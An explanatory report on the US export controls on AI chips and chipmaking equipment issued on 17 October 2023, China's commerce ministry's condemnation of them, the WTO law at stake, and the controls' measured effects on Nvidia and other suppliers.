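# China's commerce ministry and the October 2023 US controls on AI chips

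## What the US rules of 17 October 2023 changed

On 17 October 2023 the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on sales to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. It also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads. The next day a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) condemned the rules, demanded that the United States lift them and promised "necessary measures". The ministry represents China in trade disputes and runs China's export controls. Its counterpart in this dispute is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces US export controls.

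An export control is a legal limit on sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Usually the exporter must apply for a licence for a particular sale; flat bans are rare. Officials decide under a published policy, which may be to weigh each case on its merits, to lean towards approval, or to start from a "presumption of denial". Most controls apply to products, but the Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a security risk. Anyone who wants to supply them needs a licence, often for goods that other customers can buy freely.

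The first broad US controls on AI chips for China date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip with both a computing power of at least 4,800, on a scale explained below, and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Officials would presume denial for most applications. The 2022 rules also restricted supplies to Chinese factories capable of advanced production. The cut-offs include logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below and flash memory with 128 layers or more, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

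### The chip rule

Training a large AI model means spreading the work over many chips, so the speed of the links between them matters, but a chip designer can easily reduce that speed. Within months of the 2022 rules, Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, was selling China the A800 and H800, whose link speeds were just under the limit. In its new chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped the test of link speed, or "interconnect bandwidth", and based the control on two other numbers.

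Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The legal formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations.

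Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area counts only silicon with non-planar transistors, which advanced factories make, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding older silicon. The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting round a limit on single chips by buying more, smaller ones. A US official quoted by the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily called such tactics "chiplet workarounds".

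For exports to China the thresholds work as follows. Reading down, the first line that a chip meets decides its treatment.

| Performance | Chip for datacentres | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Advance notification |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Exempt |
| TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800, density of 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notification | Exempt |
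| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notification | Exempt |
| Anything lower | Not covered | Not covered |

(The CSIS guide prints 2.92 as the upper density limit in the third line. The rule has 5.92.)

Notification is a lighter procedure than a licence. The exporter tells BIS about the planned sale, and the US government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence. The right-hand column shows the consumer exemption, which depends on whether the maker designs or markets the chip for datacentres. It exempts most chips for games and personal computers, but not the fastest. Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the new requirements covered the RTX 4090, a gaming product, along with its datacentre chips.

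BIS also changed which exports need a licence. The 2022 rules depended mainly on the chip's destination. Press and other open reports had since described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS now requires a licence for controlled chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. This applies worldwide, so exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese firm's branch in Singapore just as they do to supply its head office in Shanghai. They also need a licence to supply other buyers in a further set of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, the examples given in Nvidia's filing, but BIS presumes approval in those cases. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from datacentres abroad, an issue on which BIS only asked for comments.

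### Why the A800 fell under the new rule and the H20 did not

Nvidia's A100, from which it derived the A800, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. *All In*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the chip's area as 826 square millimetres and its performance density as 6.04, which matches 4,992 ÷ 826.

The A100, whose links run at 600 gigabytes per second, met both of the 2022 conditions, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence. For the A800, Nvidia kept the same computing power but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. The 2022 rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without a licence.

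The 2023 rules dropped the link-speed test. The A800 is controlled because its TPP of 4,992 is above the 4,800 threshold. It would also have been controlled under the density test, because its performance density of 6.04 is above 5.92 and its TPP is far above 1,600. BIS evidently set the density threshold with this chip in mind; Rhodium Group describes 5.92 as just below the A100's figure.

The density test also covers some smaller chips. If a designer cut the A100 into three equal parts and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 6.04. If the designer cut it into four, each part would have a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600, and would not need a licence. Buyers can therefore still use the workaround, but only with chips so small that wiring them together becomes a serious engineering burden.

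Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is large but computes slowly for its size. It is commonly reported to perform 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and to have an area of 814 square millimetres.

- TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368. The notification tier starts at 2,400 for a chip of moderate density.
- Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91. The other way into that tier, open from a TPP of 1,600, needs a density of 3.2.

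The H20 thus falls below the first threshold by 32 points, or a little over one per cent, and below the second by about nine per cent. Under the October 2023 thresholds, Nvidia did not even have to notify BIS of a sale. Judging by these figures, Nvidia almost certainly designed the H20 to meet the letter of the rule, which is lawful, as it had done with the A800 a year earlier.

### The equipment rule

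The second rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added to the list of chipmaking machines that need an export licence. The additions cover much of the production process, including tools for growing crystal layers on the wafer, etching it, laying down very thin films of metal, heating it to repair defects and cleaning it. They also include equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits with light. BIS said that, with limited exceptions, factories use the newly listed tools only for advanced logic chips. The rule also extended the licence requirement, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

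The rules went furthest on older lithography machines, whose dominant supplier is the Dutch company ASML. US law normally doesn't cover a foreign product if its American content is below a set share, called the de minimis level. BIS set that level at zero for one class of these machines when they are bound for advanced chip production, with an exception for countries that impose an equivalent control.

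The Netherlands already had a narrower control. Both governments measured how precisely a machine lines up successive layers of a chip. The Dutch required a licence for machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better, while the new US rules extended the limit to 2.4. According to Rhodium Group, this covered an ASML model two generations older than the oldest one the Dutch controlled. Rhodium also reads the rules' zero threshold for American content as a claim of jurisdiction over machines that contain none. There was a technical case for controlling older machines, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 7-nanometre iPhone processors without extreme ultraviolet equipment. Critics could take the same fact as a sign that the controls would have gaps.

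### The Entity List notice

The third and shortest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Entity List Additions* (2023), named 13 Chinese entities. Seven have Biren in their names, three have Moore Threads, and three have neither, but BIS described the whole group as two companies and their subsidiaries. Biren and Moore Threads both design graphics and AI processors, and Rhodium Group ranked them as China's top AI chip designers.

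Anyone who wants to supply a listed entity with any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The "footnote 4" mark in the list also applies the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology.

Biren and Moore Threads have no advanced factories of their own, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry. If a foundry in Taiwan makes Biren's chips with American machines or software, US law can treat the finished chips as controlled items, even though no American company is a party to the sale. The foundry then needs a licence from BIS before it ships them to Biren. This applies even to chips below the TPP and density thresholds, because the restriction depends on the customer, not the speed of the chip.

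A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names to the Entity List by majority vote, but needs unanimity to remove one. To add an entity, it must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the entity is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Here BIS cited the development of advanced computing chips, which it argued can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. The published notice names no military customer, weapons programme or particular sale. The public case therefore rests on what the chips could do, though officials may hold evidence that they did not publish.

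### Legal status and dates

The ministry's statement referred to "final rules", but strictly speaking only the Entity List notice was a final rule. BIS issued the chip and equipment rules as "interim final" rules, which have full legal force while the agency collects comments and may still revise them. It took comments until 18 December 2023, and had already reworked the 2022 rules after receiving 43 responses.

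The Entity List notice took effect on 17 October, with a short grace period for goods already on their way. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives 16 November as the effective date of the chip rule. The Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, gives 17 November for both the chip rule and the equipment rule, and its text governs. The discrepancy is probably clerical. A BIS notice reproduced by the compliance firm Visual Compliance shows that the two rules went on public display on 18 October, one day after the announcement, and the 30 days before they took effect ran from then.

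On 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately, rather than from the rules' planned effective date, to its datacentre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the original deadline.

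### The reasons Washington gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release listed China's military modernisation first among the reasons for the controls. The Bureau argued that advanced AI can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and can be used for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited facial recognition systems that governments use to violate human rights. The changes to the 2022 rules had a narrower purpose, to "close loopholes" and keep the existing controls effective.

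The United States cites military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of joining civilian industry to defence work, to explain why a Chinese shopping site or hospital should need a licence for the same chip as the army. BIS had argued in 2022 that the policy makes it harder to tell which goods are going to a forbidden use, so a control aimed only at military buyers would miss many of those goods. The argument has force, but it has no obvious limit because it would apply to almost any useful technology. BIS relied on its choice of products to limit the controls, a method it described in the equipment rule as a "scalpel approach".

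Some of the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for the rules went beyond weapons. In the chip rule, BIS cited the US export control statute, under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. In the equipment rule, it pointed to China's plan for a self-sufficient chip industry and said one clause was meant to inhibit the "indigenization" of chipmaking equipment, because Chinese-made tools would make other controls obsolete. BIS treated these aims as means to a military end, while the ministry saw them as ordinary commercial rivalry presented as security.

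## What the ministry said, and its charge that the US overstretches national security

The ministry replied in Chinese on its website on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington announced the rules. The quotations here come from English versions by Chinese state media and the Associated Press (AP). These versions differ in a few important places.

### The statement in order

*MOC slams new chip restrictions by US* (Wang, 2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives the fullest English version of the ministry's remarks. The spokesperson noted the new rules and the additions to the Entity List, then accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and engaging in "unilateral bullying".

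The spokesperson did not define overstretching, abuse or bullying, but they can be read as separate complaints. Overstretching would mean that Washington labels ordinary trade a security matter so that it can restrict it. Abuse would mean misusing export licensing, which governments developed mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from dangerous buyers. Bullying would mean that one country sets rules that others have to live with. One charge could be true without the others. A government might have a real security worry and still write too broad a rule, or it might exaggerate the worry with the full agreement of its allies.

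The record is mixed on whether the controls were "unilateral". US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to act "in concert with our allies", according to the AP story in Fortune, and Japan and the Netherlands had by then adopted their own chip controls. But the new US rules also covered Dutch machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to control. Raimondo and her Chinese counterparts had agreed in August 2023 to exchange information about export controls, but a senior US official told AP that Washington had not discussed the parameters of the new rules with China.

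The spokesperson also said that because the chip industry is so globalised, the controls hinder normal business between companies in many countries, undermine market rules and the international trade order, and threaten the stability of supply chains. US chip companies had suffered huge losses, the spokesperson said, and companies elsewhere had also been affected.

The ministry then demanded that the United States remove its chip controls on China "without delay" and give companies of all countries a fair and predictable business environment. It also demanded that the United States work with all parties to build a stable, open and "win-win" global supply chain. Washington could remove the controls by publishing a new rule, but there would be no clear way to tell when it had met the supply chain demand. The ministry ended its statement by promising that China would take measures to protect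 its rights and interests.

The spokesperson did not name a countermeasure or a company in any of the English versions of the remarks, although the state broadcaster CGTN led with the blacklisting in *China strongly opposes U.S. inclusion of Chinese firms on entity list*. Of the two chip designers, Biren said it would appeal to the US government and Moore Threads said it was talking to "all the parties concerned", according to *China flays new US curbs on chip exports* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2023).

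The Bureau of Industry and Security had justified the rules by citing AI's military and surveillance uses. The spokesperson did not address those uses, which is the larger gap in the ministry's response. The ministry said the US was overstretching national security, but it did not say how far a legitimate security claim would extend or why these chips fall outside it.

### Where the translations differ

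China Daily published its own report on the ministry's response, and its Hong Kong edition also ran one from the state news agency Xinhua, *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). The party-owned tabloid Global Times covered the response in *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023).

| Version | Losses of US chip firms | Promise | Joint supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
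| Wang, for China Daily | "have suffered huge losses" | "all necessary measures" | Included |
| AP, in Fortune | "have suffered huge losses" | "all necessary measures" | Omitted |
| Xinhua, in China Daily | "causes heavy loss" | "necessary measures" | Omitted |
| Global Times | "will face heavy losses" | "necessary measures" | Included |
| CGTN | Omitted | "necessary measures" | Included |

The tense changes the claim about losses. "Have suffered" must refer to the first year of controls, because rules announced the day before could hardly have caused large losses yet. Readers can check that claim against company accounts, whereas "will face" is a forecast about the new rules. Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so each translator had to choose. The past tense looks more likely because AP was quoting a transcript on the ministry's website, and Bai Ming, a researcher at a trade academy under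 the ministry, made the same point in the past tense in the article by Ma and colleagues.

Less hangs on the word "all". "All necessary measures" sounds more threatening, but neither form commits China to a particular step or a date.

The versions also differ on whether the controls break the law, which the table doesn't show. In AP's version the controls "violate international trade rules", and Global Times has similar wording. In the other three, the controls damage the international economic and trade "order", which is a political complaint rather than an allegation of lawbreaking. The ministry had used the "order" phrase a year earlier, so that wording is probably closer to the original.

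The word "overstretching" is a translator's choice. CGTN wrote that the US "generalizes" the concept of national security, probably a literal translation of the Chinese verb *fanhua*. "Generalizes" is clearer, since the complaint is that Washington applies a valid concept to cases where it doesn't belong. The ministry itself prefers "overstretch" in its English texts, such as *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, from October 2025.

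### Standard wording and new wording

The ministry had made a similar charge five years earlier. When the United States restricted supplies to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, in October 2018, the ministry objected to Washington "overstating national security concerns" and placing unilateral restrictions on companies, according to China Daily's *China asks US to treat chipmaker equitably* (2018).

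The ministry had responded similarly to the October 2022 rules in a reply published on 10 October that year. Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) quotes the reply at some length. Both replies said, in nearly the same words, that the controls hinder normal trade, undermine market rules and threaten supply chains. Both also called for a stable, open and mutually beneficial supply chain, though the ministry addressed that appeal to "all parties" in 2022 and to the United States in particular in 2023.

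Other parts of the ministry's response changed. In 2022 it accused Washington of "scientific and technological hegemony", while a year later it spoke of bullying. In 2022 Washington had also just removed nine Chinese entities from its "unverified list", which imposes extra procedures on US exporters. The ministry welcomed this as a sign that cooperation works, but protested the addition of 31 others. It complained of harm to the "legitimate commercial interests" of US exporters but did not mention huge losses, and Asia News Network reported no promise of countermeasures. Compared with that reply, the main additions in 2023 were the claim of heavy US losses and the promise of measures.

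Beijing had made the charge about national security before, although it does not appear in the 2022 reply as Asia News Network reported it. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a newsletter analysis from the same month as the reply, found that official statements focused on rebuking the use of national security to justify the rules. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also accused Washington of having "abused export control measures", according to Asia Business Daily's *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. Days later, she spoke against "bullying practices" in science and technology, as China Daily's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices* (2022) reported.

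The foreign ministry began responding to the October 2023 rules before they were out. On the Friday before the announcement, when the press had reported only that Washington might tighten its controls, spokesperson Wang Wenbin condemned "forcibly seeking decoupling to serve political agenda", Global Times reported. (Decoupling means deliberately separating two economies.) The day before the announcement, spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that the US should stop "politicizing and weaponizing" trade and technology, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 16, 2023* (2023). Once the rules were public, the ministry called them "forced de-coupling for political purposes", in a statement carried by Reuters. A BBC report reprinted in EngineerIT's *US-China chip war* links these words to the October 2023 rules. This wording was nearly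 the same as Wang's, so the ministry had its answer ready before it could have read the details.

The United States had said it did not want to block China's economic development. The foreign ministry, unlike the commerce ministry, said it hoped Washington would keep to that "rather than saying one thing and doing another", in Reuters' paraphrase. This is a better argument than the charge of bullying because it rests on what Washington itself had said.

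The foreign ministry was no harsher when the subject came up again on 26 October. A reporter asked whether China would now turn away from openness as well. Mao replied that China would open its door wider, and cited a promise to lift all restrictions on foreign investment in manufacturing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2023*, 2023). Observers quoted in Shi's *New US curbs on chip exports to China set to escalate battle* called Beijing's response so far measured. The two presidents were considering meeting in San Francisco the next month, which may have been one reason for the restraint.

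The commerce ministry has kept using the same wording. It repeated all three charges when Washington issued further chip rules in December 2024, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024). Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the ministry was still accusing the United States of abusing export controls "in the name of national security". Because the ministry responds to so many different rules in the same words, it is hard to tell from those words how seriously it takes any one of them.

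### The argument behind "overstretching"

In these statements the ministry asserted its conclusion and left the steps out. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Governments should restrict trade on security grounds only in narrow cases, because they can connect almost any useful product with security somehow.
2. Buyers use the controlled chips mainly for commercial purposes.
3. So the controls serve another end, which is to hold back a competitor.

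Washington accepts, at least in public, that national security controls should have limits. Raimondo said that "the vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted" and that the controls keep a clear focus on military applications. If that is its actual position, the two governments disagree only about where those limits should be.

Her statement is accurate, since most chips are modest components for cars, phones and household appliances and fall far below the thresholds. But the number of chips restricted is a poor measure of how narrow a control is. The restricted minority includes the processors companies use to train large AI models, and losing access to those matters more than their small share of chip imports suggests. Her reply also offers no reassurance to Biren and Moore Threads, because the Entity List restricts even ordinary goods sold to them.

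The two sides disagree less about the facts behind the second premise than their rhetoric suggests. US officials don't deny that Chinese companies use these chips commercially, but reply that the chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the first controls, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), had already described the targets as "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Raimondo also cited military-civil fusion, which in Washington's view means that selling to a civilian buyer does little to ensure civilian use.

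This reply defeats the premise as an objection, because the commercial share of the chips does not determine how important the military share is. Even if 99 of every 100 controlled chips went to online shops and hospitals, the hundredth could still matter a great deal if it were used to train a system for electronic warfare.

But armies also use trucks and steel, so to justify controlling one product and not another, Washington has to show that the product adds military power the buyer could not easily get otherwise. The bureau made that case in general terms, by listing what advanced AI could do for an army. The ministry did not challenge this case by asking how much of this work needs the newest chips, or whether a military buyer, who needs fewer of them than a large internet company, could smuggle them in.

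The conclusion in step 3 does not follow even if both premises are true, because officials can make a rule too broad out of caution, without any hidden purpose. To show another purpose, the ministry would need evidence of intent. Some exists, much of it from American sources. In Brookings' *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024), Lee Branstetter argued that these controls differ from many past efforts because they aim "to inhibit the development of China's technological capabilities" and not to change Chinese behaviour. He also noted that Washington paired them with large subsidies for its own chip industry. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, the US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said in a speech that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The thresholds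 also help preserve that lead, since a fixed limit on what China may buy leaves it further behind each time the chips sold elsewhere improve.

Raimondo has said that the limits are not designed to impair China's economic growth. That is consistent with the last paragraph, because the US can aim to slow China's advanced computing without aiming to make China poorer, though success at the first would have some effect on the second. The evidence that the US wants to slow China's advanced computing is strong, and US officials have hardly hidden that aim. They regard a lead in computing as a military advantage in itself. The ministry's argument works only if commercial and security aims are separate, and for a technology like this they overlap.

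In 2025 the ministry made an accusation that fits the evidence better. In its *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation*, it accused Washington of "containment and suppression of China's development in high-tech industries, such as advanced computing". Someone who accepts that description can still think the policy is justified, but would have to defend it as containment.

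### The security exception in trade law

The idea that security exceptions should be narrow has a counterpart in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty. In January 2024 Mao Ning called the chip controls discriminatory and said they breach the GATT's most-favoured-nation principle, according to Daily News Egypt's *China slams US chip export control, suppressing China’s semiconductor industry*. Under that principle, in Article I, a member that gives one country's imports or exports an advantage must give it to all members. Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports, including restrictive licensing, but not taxes or duties.

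A licence requirement that covers China but not Germany, with a presumption of denial, looks like a breach of both. The dispute therefore depends on Article XXI, the security exception, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or trade in other goods that directly or indirectly serves to supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".

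The United States has long read the words "it considers" as applying to the whole clause, which would leave a panel (the WTO's court of first instance) nothing to judge once a government invokes its security. A panel rejected this reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It held that a government has wide discretion over what is necessary, but that the panel decides whether the action belongs to one of the three classes. The government must also state its security interests in good faith, and the measure must have some plausible connection to them.

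Washington would have a respectable defence of the chip controls under the 2019 test. It could argue that, because of China's military-civil fusion, sales to Chinese technology companies indirectly supply the army. China would answer that an online retailer buys chips to run its shopping site. The emergency clause is harder for Washington to use. On 9 December 2022 a panel ruled for China against the US tariffs on steel and aluminium. It found that the situation Washington relied on, chiefly a worldwide glut of metal, was not an emergency in the treaty's sense. Military rivalry fits the clause better than a glut of steel does, but no panel has decided whether it qualifies.

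China brought a WTO case (DS615) against the October 2022 chip controls on 12 December, three days after that ruling. It began with the required request for consultations, and could have asked for a panel if the talks failed to settle the matter within 60 days. Washington maintained that national security is not for WTO panels to judge. As of 2025 the case was still at the consultation stage, and no panel had been set up to rule on whether the controls are lawful.

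It is unclear whether China ever formally extended its WTO complaint, DS615, to the October 2023 rules. A complaint can sometimes cover later amendments to the measure it names, but the new chip rule replaced the old test with a different one, and the additions to the Entity List were separate decisions about particular companies. In 2025 the ministry said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Dumping Investigation* that US actions against Chinese chips and AI "seriously violate WTO rules", but a spokesperson's remark does not add a measure to a pending case.

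China may have had little reason to pursue a WTO case over chips. After losing the steel case, the United States appealed in January 2023 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of its members. The pending appeal keeps the steel ruling from taking effect, and Washington could block a ruling on chips in the same way. A victory would also bind China to a narrow reading of the national security exception, and two days after the ministry's statement China invoked its own national security to require export permits for graphite.

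## The claim that the controls harm companies and supply chains

The ministry claimed that the controls had caused huge losses for US chip companies, hurt companies in other countries and endangered supply chains. These claims are easier to test than its legal ones because companies publish accounts. Its complaint about obstructed business also covers Chinese firms, and Biren and Moore Threads are the obvious ones to check. The United States has changed the controls several times since 2022, so a loss can be attributed to the October 2023 rules only if it came after them and no earlier or later rule explains it better.

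### US chip companies

The claim of "huge losses" is correct only if US companies lost sales in China that they could not make up elsewhere. The US industry feared this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents nearly all US chipmakers by revenue, warned in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the industry without improving security, because foreign customers would "look elsewhere". SEMI (2023), an international association of more than 3,000 companies in the electronics supply chain, was milder, mentioning "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promising to report the effects to the administration.

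Both groups accepted the security aim. They worried about the United States acting alone, because if a Dutch or Japanese rival can still supply a Chinese factory, the American company loses the sale and China gets the machine anyway. But these were forecasts by interested parties, and neither statement included a figure for the damage.

In the quarter that ended in January 2024, the first full one under the new rules, Nvidia's datacentre sales to China "declined significantly", according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. Chief financial officer Colette Kress put China at a "mid-single-digit percentage" of datacentre revenue, down from as much as a quarter, Fortune (2024) reported. Datacentre revenue was $18.4 billion, of which five per cent is about $0.9 billion and 25 per cent is $4.6 billion. Kress linked the fall to the October rules, as quoted in the South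 China Morning Post's *Tech war*. This is the ministry's best evidence on the October 2023 rules in particular, because the drop was large and immediate and the company itself named the cause.

In the same quarter, however, Nvidia's total datacentre revenue was up 409 per cent on the year before. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia had told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was so strong. A cancelled Chinese order cost Nvidia little while customers elsewhere were buying almost every AI chip it could get made.

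The annual figures in Nvidia's *Segment Information* look different again. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023, and most of it came before the new rules.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
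| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the first full year under the October 2023 rules, when it could freely sell the H20, a chip that complied with the new thresholds. The figures include gaming chips and count customers by the location of their headquarters, so some of the goods may have gone to other countries. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse in Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers.

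In April 2025, Washington began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. It sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under licences granted later that year. The October 2023 rules probably contributed to the charge, though they did not cause it directly. Nvidia had designed the H20 around those rules for a single market, and few buyers elsewhere would want it once that market closed.

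If Chinese customers had kept their 19 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, they would have spent about $47 billion instead of $20 billion. The difference of about $27 billion is a high estimate of Nvidia's loss, because it assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand and that Nvidia could have had the extra chips made. Most of the difference results from decisions made in 2025.

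By late 2026 Nvidia had little datacentre business left in China. It shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper products there in the quarter to October, according to the Global Times report *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). That was about two per cent of its datacentre revenue. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), and its forecast excludes Chinese datacentre revenue.

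Nvidia's total revenue rose from $27.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, and was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone. The ministry's phrase "huge losses" fits the large amount of money Nvidia could have earned without the controls, but the controls have not made the company smaller or weaker than it was in 2023.

### The New York Fed study

Nvidia is a poor guide to the rest of the industry, because the AI boom would have hidden almost any loss. The best evidence on other companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. They collected the dates on which BIS put Chinese organisations on the Entity List or one of two related lists, then used a database of commercial relationships to find the US companies that supplied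 those organisations.

The first test compared how each supplier's shares moved, from ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it, with how the researchers estimated they would normally have moved with the market. The sample covers 250 such events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. On average the shares fell 2.5 per cent more than expected, a loss of $857 million per supplier, or roughly $130 billion across all 156.

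The second test, by Crosignani and colleagues, used company accounts to compare affected suppliers with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after a listing. Revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and employment by 6.6 per cent, but investment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that Washington had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. They did not replace them with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

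The researchers excluded 17 of the 156 cases from the accounts test, those in which the first listing of a customer had not produced the supplier's sharpest share price fall. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included. The $130 billion is a sum over 13 years of listings and is based on what investors expected at the time, so it is not an annual cost or a measure of profits actually lost.

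The study's share price data end in 2022, so it cannot measure the effect of the October 2023 rules. It also measures the effect of Washington listing a customer, which makes it a better guide to the Entity List notice than to the chip thresholds, though Biren and Moore Threads, which the notice listed, were young companies with little revenue. The study does support the ministry's claim that harm has already happened ("have suffered"), at least for US suppliers of listed Chinese firms. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the damage extended to investors, as US mutual funds with more exposure to such suppliers had more volatile returns and performed worse.

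### Companies in other countries

If the ministry was right about companies elsewhere, their sales should have fallen, or their plants in China should have had trouble getting supplies. In the New York Fed study, however, a Chinese company's suppliers outside the United States had higher revenue on average after Washington listed the company. The effect was stronger for suppliers in US-allied countries, which probably make the closest substitutes for American goods.

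The researchers cite ASML as an example. Listed Chinese companies bought more of its lithography machines while US controls kept American technology from them. The Dutch government restricted the sales only years later, under US pressure. The US trade bodies had complained of exactly this, and the October 2023 equipment rule was partly an attempt to stop it.

Ma and colleagues reported that ASML expected the rules to apply to a limited number of advanced factories in China and to affect "the regional split" of its sales in the medium to long term. Such a change would not necessarily reduce its total sales. Compliance may be a heavier burden, as Rhodium Group pointed out. Many Chinese sites make both advanced and older chips, so a supplier has to establish which production line a machine or spare part is for.

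The South Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix had a different problem, because they own factories in China and need American equipment to run them. Rhodium Group says the October 2022 rules set off an overnight scramble for licences, followed by months of negotiation. The October 2023 rules were easier on such companies because they included exemptions for partner countries and a temporary licence, valid to the end of 2025, to give companies time to find other suppliers.

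In August 2025 Washington removed the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, along with one registered under Intel's name, from a list of pre-approved recipients of US goods. MOFCOM protested that the United States had turned export controls into a tool and would damage the stability of supply chains. Its case was stronger than in October 2023, because Washington was withdrawing a permission under which two companies from an allied country had kept their factories running.

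The United States was still widening the controls in November 2026. Tao and Chi reported that a new rule added licence requirements for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and for some foreign datacentres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Datacentre operators may now have to identify their final users.

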